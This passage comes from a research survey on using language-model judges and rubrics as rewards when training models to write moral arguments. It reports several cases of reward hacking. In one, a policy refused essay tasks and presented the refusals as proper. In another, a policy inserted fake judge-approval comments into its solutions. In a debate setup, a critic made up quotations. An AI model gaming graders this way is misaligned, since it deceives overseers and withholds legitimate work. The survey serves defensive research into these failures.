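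Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, separated length from substance more carefully. They built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. They then gave some answers extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. When content was equal, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the answer with the extra clauses to the one without, and the answer with more formatting to the one with less. But it penalized obvious padding, which suggests that it was responding to the appearance of substance rather than to length.

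Xu and colleagues then had 15 models compare 30 answers in pairs, and checked how many of the five fully correct answers ranked in the top five. Llama-3.1-8B put half of them there and GPT-4o-mini 56%, and more comparisons did not improve these results. Most of the stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, put all five there, although some of these results come from a single set of answers. A strong judge may be much harder to exploit in this way, but developers often train with cheap judges because a training run needs so many verdicts.

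An obvious remedy is to estimate the bias from the judge's verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show why this doesn't work. Let θ be an answer's quality, *x* be 1 if it has the empty elaboration and 0 if not, and *c* be the judge's liking for elaboration. The verdicts depend only on the apparent quality

$$\varphi = \theta + c\,x$$

If elaborated answers come out one point ahead on average, they may really be one point better, or they may be no better and *c* may be 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 gave no information about which was true.

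Showing the judge a terse and an elaborated version of the same content does help. The two versions are equal in quality, so any preference that remains after allowing for the order of presentation is bias. Trusted labels from people can also settle whether a preference is bias. A correction for length and formatting fitted to such labels raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58% to 86% on a set of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive. But when Xu and colleagues corrected for length without labels, the ranking got worse for news summaries, where people did prefer the longer ones.

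Other biases concern tone and opinion. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone even when the content is wrong. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) adds preferences for majority beliefs and emotional expression. These are summaries of other research, so they show that the biases occur but not how strong they are in current models.

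Vague criteria can leave a judge as easily swayed by polished writing as an overall judgment would. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer about a shop's returns. A judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day limit when the policy allows 30 days.

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing or that of related models, compares formats more directly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding commas, so they knew when a judge was wrong. Self-preference was about as strong when judges marked each instruction separately as when they gave one score. It was considerably stronger when they compared two answers.

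The judge in this study produced its single score by estimating what fraction of the instructions an answer met, so the score was not purely holistic. The study does show that precise criteria don't prevent favoritism. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. A policy unrelated to its judge might gain from this bias by learning to write like the judge, though Pombal and colleagues didn't train such a policy.

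### Biases that look like virtues

The features that judges tend to favor in a moral essay look like qualities a good essay should have. This makes them harder to separate from real quality than a confident tone is in a factual answer, where someone can check whether the claim is correct.

| Feature | Virtue it resembles | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | Clear thinking | Whether each step supports the next |
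| Confident tone | A well-supported conclusion | Whether the reasons justify that much confidence |
| Empty elaboration | Thoroughness | Whether deleting it would weaken the argument |
| Equal space for both sides | Fairness | Whether the essay answers the other side's best objection |
| Majority opinion | Good sense | Whether the essay gives a reason for holding it |
| Expressions of regret | Moral seriousness | Whether the essay says what is lost and why that is acceptable |

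These studies didn't measure whether model judges favor balance, so that row is a guess. It is plausible because model judges read many essays in which a fair-minded tone goes with careful argument, and they probably sometimes mistake the tone for careful argument.

CHERRL's findings suggest that features such as fluency and balance would be easy to find and easy to exploit. Good moral essays are probably more fluent and balanced than bad ones, so training would reinforce both from the start. A language model can also write a balanced paragraph much more easily than a sound reply to an objection.

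For example, a capable holistic judge would probably mark Essay B down as it stands, because it reads like a list. A policy trained against that judge might turn the list into graceful prose. It might add an admission that no answer will satisfy everyone, a sympathetic paragraph on the patient with decades to gain, another on the patient with months to live, and some regret that the hospital has to choose at all, before concluding that a lottery respects everyone's dignity. The new essay would sound like the work of a thoughtful person, but it still wouldn't explain why equal dignity calls for equal chances.

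A judge that accepts this essay shows what *BiasScope* (2026) calls fallacy-oversight bias, the tendency to check whether the conclusion is right and miss faults in the reasoning, such as circularity. In ethics, where a judge can't look up the right conclusion, this bias would mean rewarding essays the judge agrees with.

### High marks for empty answers

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happens when a policy trains against single verdicts. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score a large collection of answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and trained policies against those judges.

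Policies learned to exploit every judge that gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Before policy training began, the largest judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, with a reliability of 0.88.

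Liu and colleagues then gave that judge a rubric for each question, written by gpt-oss-120b. This raised its agreement only slightly, to 0.90, and the policies still hacked it. Because the same model was severely hacked with and without criteria, the study supports the view that holistic judges are exploitable but doesn't show that rubrics are safer, at least when the judge turns the criteria into one score. It also doesn't show that the two are equally exploitable, since it wasn't designed to compare how much optimization pressure each could withstand.

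Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed much better. Policies trained against them also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, as long as the judges had learned from its written reasoning. Judges that reasoned briefly were easier to exploit than those that reasoned at length.

But when Liu and colleagues read the answers from one of these policies, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it declined and presented the refusal as the proper response. All 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. Yet the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

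Both the training judge and two stronger models gave high marks to answers with almost no content. A person would see the problem immediately. An answer that declines to write an essay on a hospital lottery doesn't mention fairness or state a conclusion about lotteries, so a rubric that checks for even a few such elements might also catch it, if the judge marked each one separately and accurately. Crude criteria are therefore useful as a minimum standard, even though they are poor at identifying the best essay.

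### Faults that nobody listed

Defenders of holistic judgment rightly reply that a judge reading the whole essay can penalize faults that no one thought to list. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious padding although no criterion mentioned it. In the Scale AI study, judges without a rubric detected that trained answers had become long and inaccurate.

Whether an overall judgment is exploited depends first on whether the judge recognizes the fault. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the empty answers, but the model still gave them high marks. A judge that misses a fault even after a warning won't find it unprompted. A missing premise is probably harder to notice than an unnecessary paragraph, because the judge has to work out what the argument needs rather than react to something on the page.

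The judge also has to find the fault among many competing drafts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a group with four to seven faulty alternatives than at comparing it with one faulty alternative at a time. Accuracy dropped most when the faults lay in the process rather than the final output. A plausible but circular argument has more chances to win when the judge selects from 16 essays than in a single comparison.

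Some faults are invisible in any one essay. A sentence granting that reasonable people disagree is fine on its own and becomes a fault only when the policy puts it in every essay. The CHERRL researchers met this problem when trying to detect hacking. Monitors that examined each sampled stage of training separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs. An agent that compared answers from different stages detected hacking in all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began fell outside the expected ranges by a total of only 11 steps. A holistic judge that marks one essay at a time has the same limitation as the monitors, because it cannot compare essays.

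Penalizing a fault can also teach the policy to hide it. GPT-4o-mini penalized obvious filler but always preferred authoritative-sounding filler, so training a policy against it would reward replacing the first kind with the second. The reply holds throughout training only if the judge also recognizes the disguised versions.

A developer can test for this before training by adapting Xu and colleagues' paired design, with essays A and B each written in both plain and polished prose. The gap between an essay's two versions measures how much polish improves the judge's verdict. The most important comparison is between plain A and polished B. If B wins, averaging more verdicts will only make that result more consistent. If A wins, the developer should still repeat the test during training with essays from the current policy, because the policy may by then have learned to use a feature that nobody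 thought to test.

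## Comparing two arguments instead of marking each

A judge that gives two essays the same score can often still say which is better. This makes pairwise comparison attractive for training, since the drafts a policy writes for one question tend to be close in quality. But an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, can easily decide a close comparison.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The policy writes a group of *n* drafts in answer to one question, and the judge compares them in pairs. Each draft's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, define it as

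$$w_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[i \succ j]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the judge prefers draft *i* to draft *j* and 0 otherwise. In a group of 16, a draft that beats 12 of the other 15 gets 0.8. Training then treats these win rates like ordinary scores. If the judge can declare ties, each tied draft gets half a win.

Judges often favor an essay because it is shown first or second. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, dealt with this by showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts. Showing each pair once, in a random order, requires fewer judgments. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that position bias then adds noise but doesn't push training in any direction, because the order doesn't depend on the essays' content.

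Comparing every pair of *n* drafts takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for 8 drafts and 120 for 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that. The extra time can be manageable if the comparisons run in parallel. When Wang and colleagues trained an image generator with pairwise comparisons, the time per training step rose from 3 seconds to 7 with groups of 8, and from 5 seconds to 22 with groups of 16. A judge can also rank the whole group in one request, which gives an order for every pair. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to do this according to a principle written in plain language.

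### Why comparing can be more accurate

Yu used a simulated spacecraft-landing game to test whether language models compare attempts more accurately than they score them. Two Gemini models read descriptions of landing attempts, and Yu checked their judgments against the game's own score. The table shows how often each method put two attempts in the right order, counting a tie as half right.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
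|---|---|---|
| Scoring each attempt from 0 to 10 | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Comparing two attempts | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Ranking a whole group | 64.3% | 65.7% |

Scoring did worse largely because about half the pairs tied. When the scores differed, simple arithmetic shows they were right about 63% of the time for the weaker model and 61% for the stronger one. Averaging several scores for each attempt might therefore recover some of the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with general requests. The judge used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs tied. Asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly nearly always produced a winner and revealed differences the scores had hidden.

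Comparison didn't help Yu's judges with nearly equal attempts, where every method was close to chance. This caused trouble in training. Yu wanted the spacecraft to finish on the left half of the landing pad, which doesn't affect the game's score, and the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of test pairs. But in the first training runs, every attempt crashed. Early in training the judge was almost always comparing two crashes, and the descriptions left out details such as speed that would have shown which was closer to a landing. With better descriptions, the policy learned to finish on the left in all five runs, but it landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective.

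A judge of moral essays could fail in the same way. It might reliably prefer a clearly better essay but be unable to choose between two drafts that both fail to support their conclusions. A weak policy may write mostly such drafts, so the developer should test the judge on pairs of the policy's early drafts as well as on pairs with an obvious winner.

Comparison also removes differences in strictness between questions. A judge might mark every essay on euthanasia more harshly than essays on hospital lotteries, but this doesn't affect which of two essays on the same question wins. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, show mathematically that learning from differences can remove this source of error when fitting a reward model, but can also make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better. The advantage matters less when training already measures each draft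 against its group's average, because subtracting the average also cancels the strictness.

### Win rates in image generation

The best evidence that comparison reduces reward hacking comes from Wang and colleagues' work on images. When they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with reward models that score one image at a time, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, they became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. Training on win rates avoided both faults.

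To find out why, they converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. The table shows the results on UniGenBench, their test of how well images match written requests.

| Training reward | UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| None | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 |

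Converting the scores greatly reduced the drift toward darkness, although no model compared any images. Some of the protection therefore comes from the conversion itself, and a developer can get it without running comparisons. Direct comparisons produced a much larger gain on the test, but they also used a different reward model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from comparing and how much from a better reward model.

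Wang and colleagues blame the way training rescales scores. Training divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so when all the scores are close, tiny gaps turn into large differences in reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because win rates also exaggerate tiny gaps. After rescaling, scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 give the same rewards as win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

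Win rates limit how much a draft can gain by scoring far above the others. Suppose seven of eight drafts have slightly different scores between 7.0 and 7.1, and the eighth scores 9 because it takes some trick to an extreme. After rescaling, the eighth draft's reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above average with scores, but only about 1.5 with win rates. Once a draft beats all the others, making the trick more extreme doesn't increase its reward in that group. But a judge that favors dark images will still rank the darkest one first in every group, so the policy can keep drifting, though more slowly.

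Ignoring the size of a win can also hide rare disasters. In an example from Yu, one option always scores 0, while another scores 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of comparisons, although its average is −1.1. Similarly, a policy could win most comparisons by writing slightly more elegant essays while occasionally defending something monstrous. Ordinary scores don't necessarily prevent this, because Yu found that training still favored the second option when it rescaled scores within each group.

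### When comparison was hacked faster

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much less encouraging results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or training against a model judge, to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training and could solve only about 67% of the test problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

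In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. It voted eight times, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the solution had already been approved. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

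The researchers then showed the judge two solutions and asked it to choose the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one, but the policy hacked this reward faster than a baseline with the same number of judgments. The researchers say the judge was basing its choices on something other than correctness.

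A likely reason is that in many pairs the solutions were both correct or both wrong. If each solution has a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the other, both are correct in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In those 58% of pairs, something other than correctness, such as presentation, must decide the winner. The share is higher if some problems are easier than others. The baseline judge could pass both correct solutions, so the more polished one earned no extra reward.

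They also tried to make solutions easier to check by requiring numbered, length-limited steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the policy's mathematical reasoning. This suggests that breaking an argument into small pieces doesn't make a judge hard to exploit, though the experiment didn't test rubrics, since the judge still gave one verdict.

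The pairwise result is preliminary, because the researchers measured it on problems the policy had trained on and didn't study the hacked solutions in detail. It also contrasts with the result of Ryu and colleagues, who improved a medical policy by rewarding it for beating an untrained model's answers. Their judge had a rubric, so it had more basis for choosing when neither answer was plainly wrong.

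Judges that compare two arguments still need to reason carefully. When Liu and colleagues repeated part of their study with pairwise judges, those that reasoned before deciding again produced higher-scoring policies than those that didn't. One small policy outscored several leading models on Arena-Hard, but this is weak evidence of quality because empty answers had earned very high marks there in the main experiment.

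### Irrelevant features in close comparisons

Tripathi and colleagues directly measured how easily irrelevant features sway each kind of verdict. They took pairs of answers to general requests and recorded which answer a judge preferred. Then they had a model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, be wordier or flatter the user, and asked the judge again.

The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The three kinds of rewriting worked about equally well. Larger judges weren't consistently better. Llama 3.3-70B changed its preference in 38% of comparisons, and the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B did so in 33%. The test had no objective way to check quality, so some rewrites may have improved the answer, but that wouldn't explain why the two formats differed so much.

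In a second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, and a program could verify this. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them, they declared a permitted tie in only 2% to 7%. They were told to consider only the formatting, but they mostly favored answers that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering.

These results fit Yu's. A judge comparing two arguments is more sensitive to differences of every kind, so it notices small improvements it would miss when scoring each argument separately, but it also responds to irrelevant features it would otherwise ignore. Those features affect scores less partly because scores are coarse. Which format works better in training depends on how the drafts differ. Once most drafts in a group are about equally well argued, they differ mostly in style, and a judge that has to choose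 a winner will reward style.

In Yu's paper, mistakes on nearly equal pairs do little harm, but that result doesn't hold if the judge settles every close comparison in favor of the more confident draft.

For moral essays, the judge should be allowed to declare a tie, and the developer should check that it does. Plain and polished versions of the same essay make a good test, because the right verdict is a tie. If the judge regularly picks the polished version, the developer should either change its instructions or count a win only when the judge names a difference in the reasoning. The second fix would still need testing, since a judge can invent a reason for a choice it made on style.

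### Comparing an argument with a criticism of it

The DeepMind team had more success when the second text criticized the first. In this version, which they call debate, the policy writes a solution and then, in a separate role as critic, argues briefly that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both texts. If the solution gets a share *r* of the votes, the critic gets 1 − *r*, so each role gains only when the other loses.

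Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the single-answer baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge still distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Where there is no answer key, this stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't know when to stop training.

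The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got more reward by winning. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. Giving the policy a chance to reply helped that judge stay accurate for longer.

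A critic could point out in one sentence that essay B doesn't show how any of its considerations favors a lottery. But the critic could also object that essay A never mentions dependents, and the judge would have to recognize that A's argument doesn't need to. In mathematics, the judge can dismiss an objection that doesn't affect the final answer, but there is no such test in ethics. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect in subjective fields.

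### Why win rates can hide a decline

When every draft comes from the current policy, the average win rate can't show whether the drafts are getting better or worse. Each comparison produces one win, or two halves if it is a tie, so *n* drafts always share *n*(*n* − 1)/2 wins. The average win rate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If every draft gets worse by the same amount, each one still wins as often as before. Kenton and colleagues had a related problem in debate: a steady win rate could mean that both roles had stopped learning or that both were improving together. They paired solutions from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages, and found signs that learning had largely stopped about 40% of the way through training.

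For essays, a simple remedy is a fixed set of comparison essays written before training. At regular intervals, a judge compares the policy's current drafts with them. Suppose the drafts start out equal to the fixed essays, and the chance of winning follows the standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{draft wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_{\text{draft}} - q_{\text{fixed}})}}$$

Here *q* is quality as the judge sees it. If every draft loses one point of quality, the average win rate against other drafts stays at 50%, but the win rate against the fixed essays falls to 27%.

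The set should include weak, middling and strong essays on each question, because a win rate near 0% or 100% leaves little room to show further change. The developer should also keep these essays out of training, or the policy may learn to beat them without arguing better.

The choice of judge matters even more. If the policy is exploiting the training judge, its win rate under that judge will rise against the fixed essays too. Another model may share the weakness, as GPT-4.1 did in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, so human experts should judge some of the comparisons without knowing which essay is which.

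Fixed essays can also help a judge that scores one essay at a time. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested judges with and without a reference answer. The reference raised average agreement with people's preferences from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In ethics, a single reference essay is risky because the judge may mark down essays that reach a different conclusion.

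### When the essays defend opposite conclusions

A judge comparing an essay for lotteries with an essay against them may be tempted to choose the conclusion it agrees with. Even a mild preference can have a large effect over time. Suppose half of 16 drafts favor a lottery, half favor ranking patients by expected benefit, and all are equally well argued. The judge has no preference between drafts on the same side but picks the lottery draft in 60% of the mixed pairs. If every draft is compared with every other, lottery drafts win 55.3% of their comparisons on average and ranking drafts win 44.7%.

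Training then produces more lottery drafts, but this doesn't reduce the pressure. With 12 lottery drafts and four ranking drafts, the lottery drafts win 52.7% of the time and the ranking drafts 42.0%. The gap is still 10.7 points, and it stays the same until no ranking drafts are left. The average win rate is 50% throughout, so the reward doesn't show that the policy has stopped defending one side.

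The developer can prevent this by telling the policy which conclusion to defend and comparing only drafts on the same side. The average win rate is then 50% on each side, so neither conclusion gains an advantage. For 16 drafts split evenly, this also reduces the number of comparisons from 120 to 56. However, the policy learns nothing about which conclusion has the better case. That is acceptable for training it to argue but not for training it to give advice.

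Mixed pairs are still useful for testing the judge. If it prefers essay A to essay B, but prefers B to an equally strong essay against lotteries, the conclusion is probably swaying it. Pairs of strong opposing essays, like those Chiu and colleagues collected, measure this more directly, because a fair judge should choose each side about half the time. Thirty pairs are too few, because the standard error is about 9 percentage points and a 60–40 preference could easily be chance. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points. The pairs should also all address the same question, because a preference for lotteries and a preference against some other policy could cancel out in an average over many topics.

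A policy can also exploit same-side comparisons by defending too weak a claim. The judge should credit a well-placed limit like essay A's, but a policy could go further and defend only the claim that a lottery is sometimes permissible, which is easy to support and hardly answers the question. The prompt should therefore specify the decision the hospital faces, and the judge should rule against an essay that avoids it.

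## Rotating, revising and hiding criteria

A rubric that never changes gives a policy time to learn how to exploit it. Developers can rotate the criteria by scoring each training step on a random part of a fixed list, revise the list as the policy changes, or hide it from the writer. All three measures seem to make the rubric harder to exploit, but they protect against different problems.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

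Yang and colleagues, who stated the fixed-target claim in August 2026, also tested a simple remedy called rubric dropout. At each training step, it removes a random share of a question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the weighted score from the rest. They named it after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one part.

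Within a step, the same selection of criteria applies to all 16 answers to a question. Otherwise, one answer could score higher than another just because its criteria were easier. The judge still marks the whole rubric in a single request, so the method needs no extra judging.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on separate questions, using the hardest part of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, gave the reference scores. The table shows the average reference score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

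| Domain and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains, 7.0 points in science and 3.0 in medicine, came mostly from a slower decline. For the largest model, dropout raised the best score reached during training by at most 2.3 points. By step 600, that model's science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but the peak is hard to identify with moral essays.

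In science, the criteria that gained most from dropout were fairly close to what a moral argument needs. At step 600, the largest model's answers met 41.9% of the criteria asking for a comparison without dropout, and 55.9% with half the criteria dropped. For criteria asking about limitations, the figures were 52.4% and 64.8%. Criteria asking for examples gained only about four points.

Dropping too many criteria does harm. In medicine, the largest model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differed most. This scored 27.0, below the 28.2 for an unchanged rubric. They suspect the extra weight put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

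Most of these results come from single training runs, and the one repeated setting undermines the best medical result. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2 in one run, which produced the three-point gain, and 23.1 in the other, which is slightly below the score without dropout. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing because they are about twice the difference between those two runs, but they also need repeating.

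### Near-duplicate criteria

Rubrics often include several criteria for the same thing. In one RubricHub rubric, about an elbow injury common in small children, three criteria give credit for saying that the injury becomes less common after age five. Dropping one still leaves two that give credit for the same sentence.

If each of *r* near-duplicate criteria has an independent chance *f* of being dropped, the chance that all of them are dropped is *f<sup>r</sup>*. With half the criteria dropped, three near-duplicates are all dropped 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Block dropout keeps or drops them together as one block, so the requirement they share disappears 50% of the time.

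The leftover duplicates matter a lot. In a small sample of science answers, dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward between answers. Yang and colleagues estimate that block dropout would remove about 30%.

The blocks were formed before training, based on how similar the criteria were in wording. In science, block dropout beat independent dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points at all three model sizes. In medicine, the reported advantage was 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from one of two pairs of runs on the 4-billion-parameter model. In the other pair, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

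A moral rubric could easily contain "appeals to fairness", "discusses equal treatment" and "considers whether the lottery is just", especially if it pools criteria from several points of view. These belong in one block, but "states the strongest objection" and "answers the strongest objection" test different abilities despite their similar wording. In an early trial with a slightly looser similarity threshold, Yang and colleagues found blocks whose criteria shared only a topic, so a developer should read the blocks before using them.

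### Why rotation leaves essay B ahead

Rotation changes which criteria count at a given step, but not how much each counts on average. Let *u* be an answer's lead over the average of its group, and δ<sub>k</sub> its lead on criterion *k*, which has weight *w<sub>k</sub>*. If each criterion has an independent chance *f* of being dropped, then before training rescales the scores

$$E[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

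Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, which makes no difference once training rescales the scores. Its main effect is therefore to add noise. The noise is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one or two heavily weighted criteria, and smaller for one that is slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes the model slower to learn tricks aimed at a single criterion, although they call this an intuition rather than an established explanation.

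For moral essays, the same noise may favor the wrong kind of answer, because essay A's advantage comes from two heavily weighted criteria, while essay B's comes from mentioning five things in passing.

The invented rubric gave B 9 points and A 8. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, B scores higher in 50.0% of selections, A scores higher in 29.7%, and they tie in the rest. B leads by half a point on average, so training still favors B. If the rubric had only its nine presence criteria, A could never score higher than B, because rotation cannot add a criterion that the list lacks.

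The developer could instead keep the two support criteria at every step and drop only presence criteria. A would then score higher in 81.3% of selections and B in 3.1%. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria from dropout but didn't test it. Always keeping the support criteria has the same effect, on average, as doubling their weight relative to the others, so it doesn't help when every draft fails them.

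### Revising the criteria during training

A developer can find gaps in a rubric by examining the policy's answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. The language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric.

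Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer gets full marks even if it adds a correct but irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing answers can expose such padding. One criterion that emerged during training required answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", and that criterion would count against essay B.

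The table shows how the trained policies did on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers to general requests.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Single rating without criteria | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Rubric plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
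| Rubric plus criteria from comparisons with the untrained model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Rubric plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Criteria drawn from comparisons worked better than criteria drawn from single answers. But adjusting for length cut the gain over the human-written rubric from about 8 points to about 3, and the fixed general criteria then did nearly as well. Much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

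Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the direction of training is then at most

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le C\,\|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1$$

where each *g* is the direction in which a score pushes the policy, the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria, and *C* depends on the policy. Each genuine criterion added to the rubric lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that criteria simply add up and that the judge marks them correctly, and both assumptions are doubtful for moral essays. It also doesn't cover the harm from adding a criterion that has nothing to do with quality.

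In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used both permanent and changing criteria to train a model that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a report. Before training, GPT-4.1 used search results to write criteria for most questions, and these applied throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 read the model's answers and added positive criteria, which rewarded useful points the list had missed, and negative criteria, which penalized faults such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The changing criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the advantage grew as training went on.

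To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues delete any non-permanent criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keep those on which scores vary most. This seems to conflict with the finding that giving extra weight to the most variable criteria did worse than leaving the rubric alone, but the studies aren't directly comparable, because that one reweighted a fixed list while Shao and colleagues kept adding new criteria. The deletion rule has a more obvious problem for moral essays, because if every early draft fails "The premises support the conclusion", the rule would delete that criterion before the policy could learn to meet it. Criteria for support therefore belong in the permanent part of the rubric.

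A revision can also change the wording of a criterion. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) try to fix what they call vacuous credit, where a judge passes a criterion that nothing in the answer meets. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

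One method gives each criterion three marks: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three marks. Between stages of training, the method shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones.

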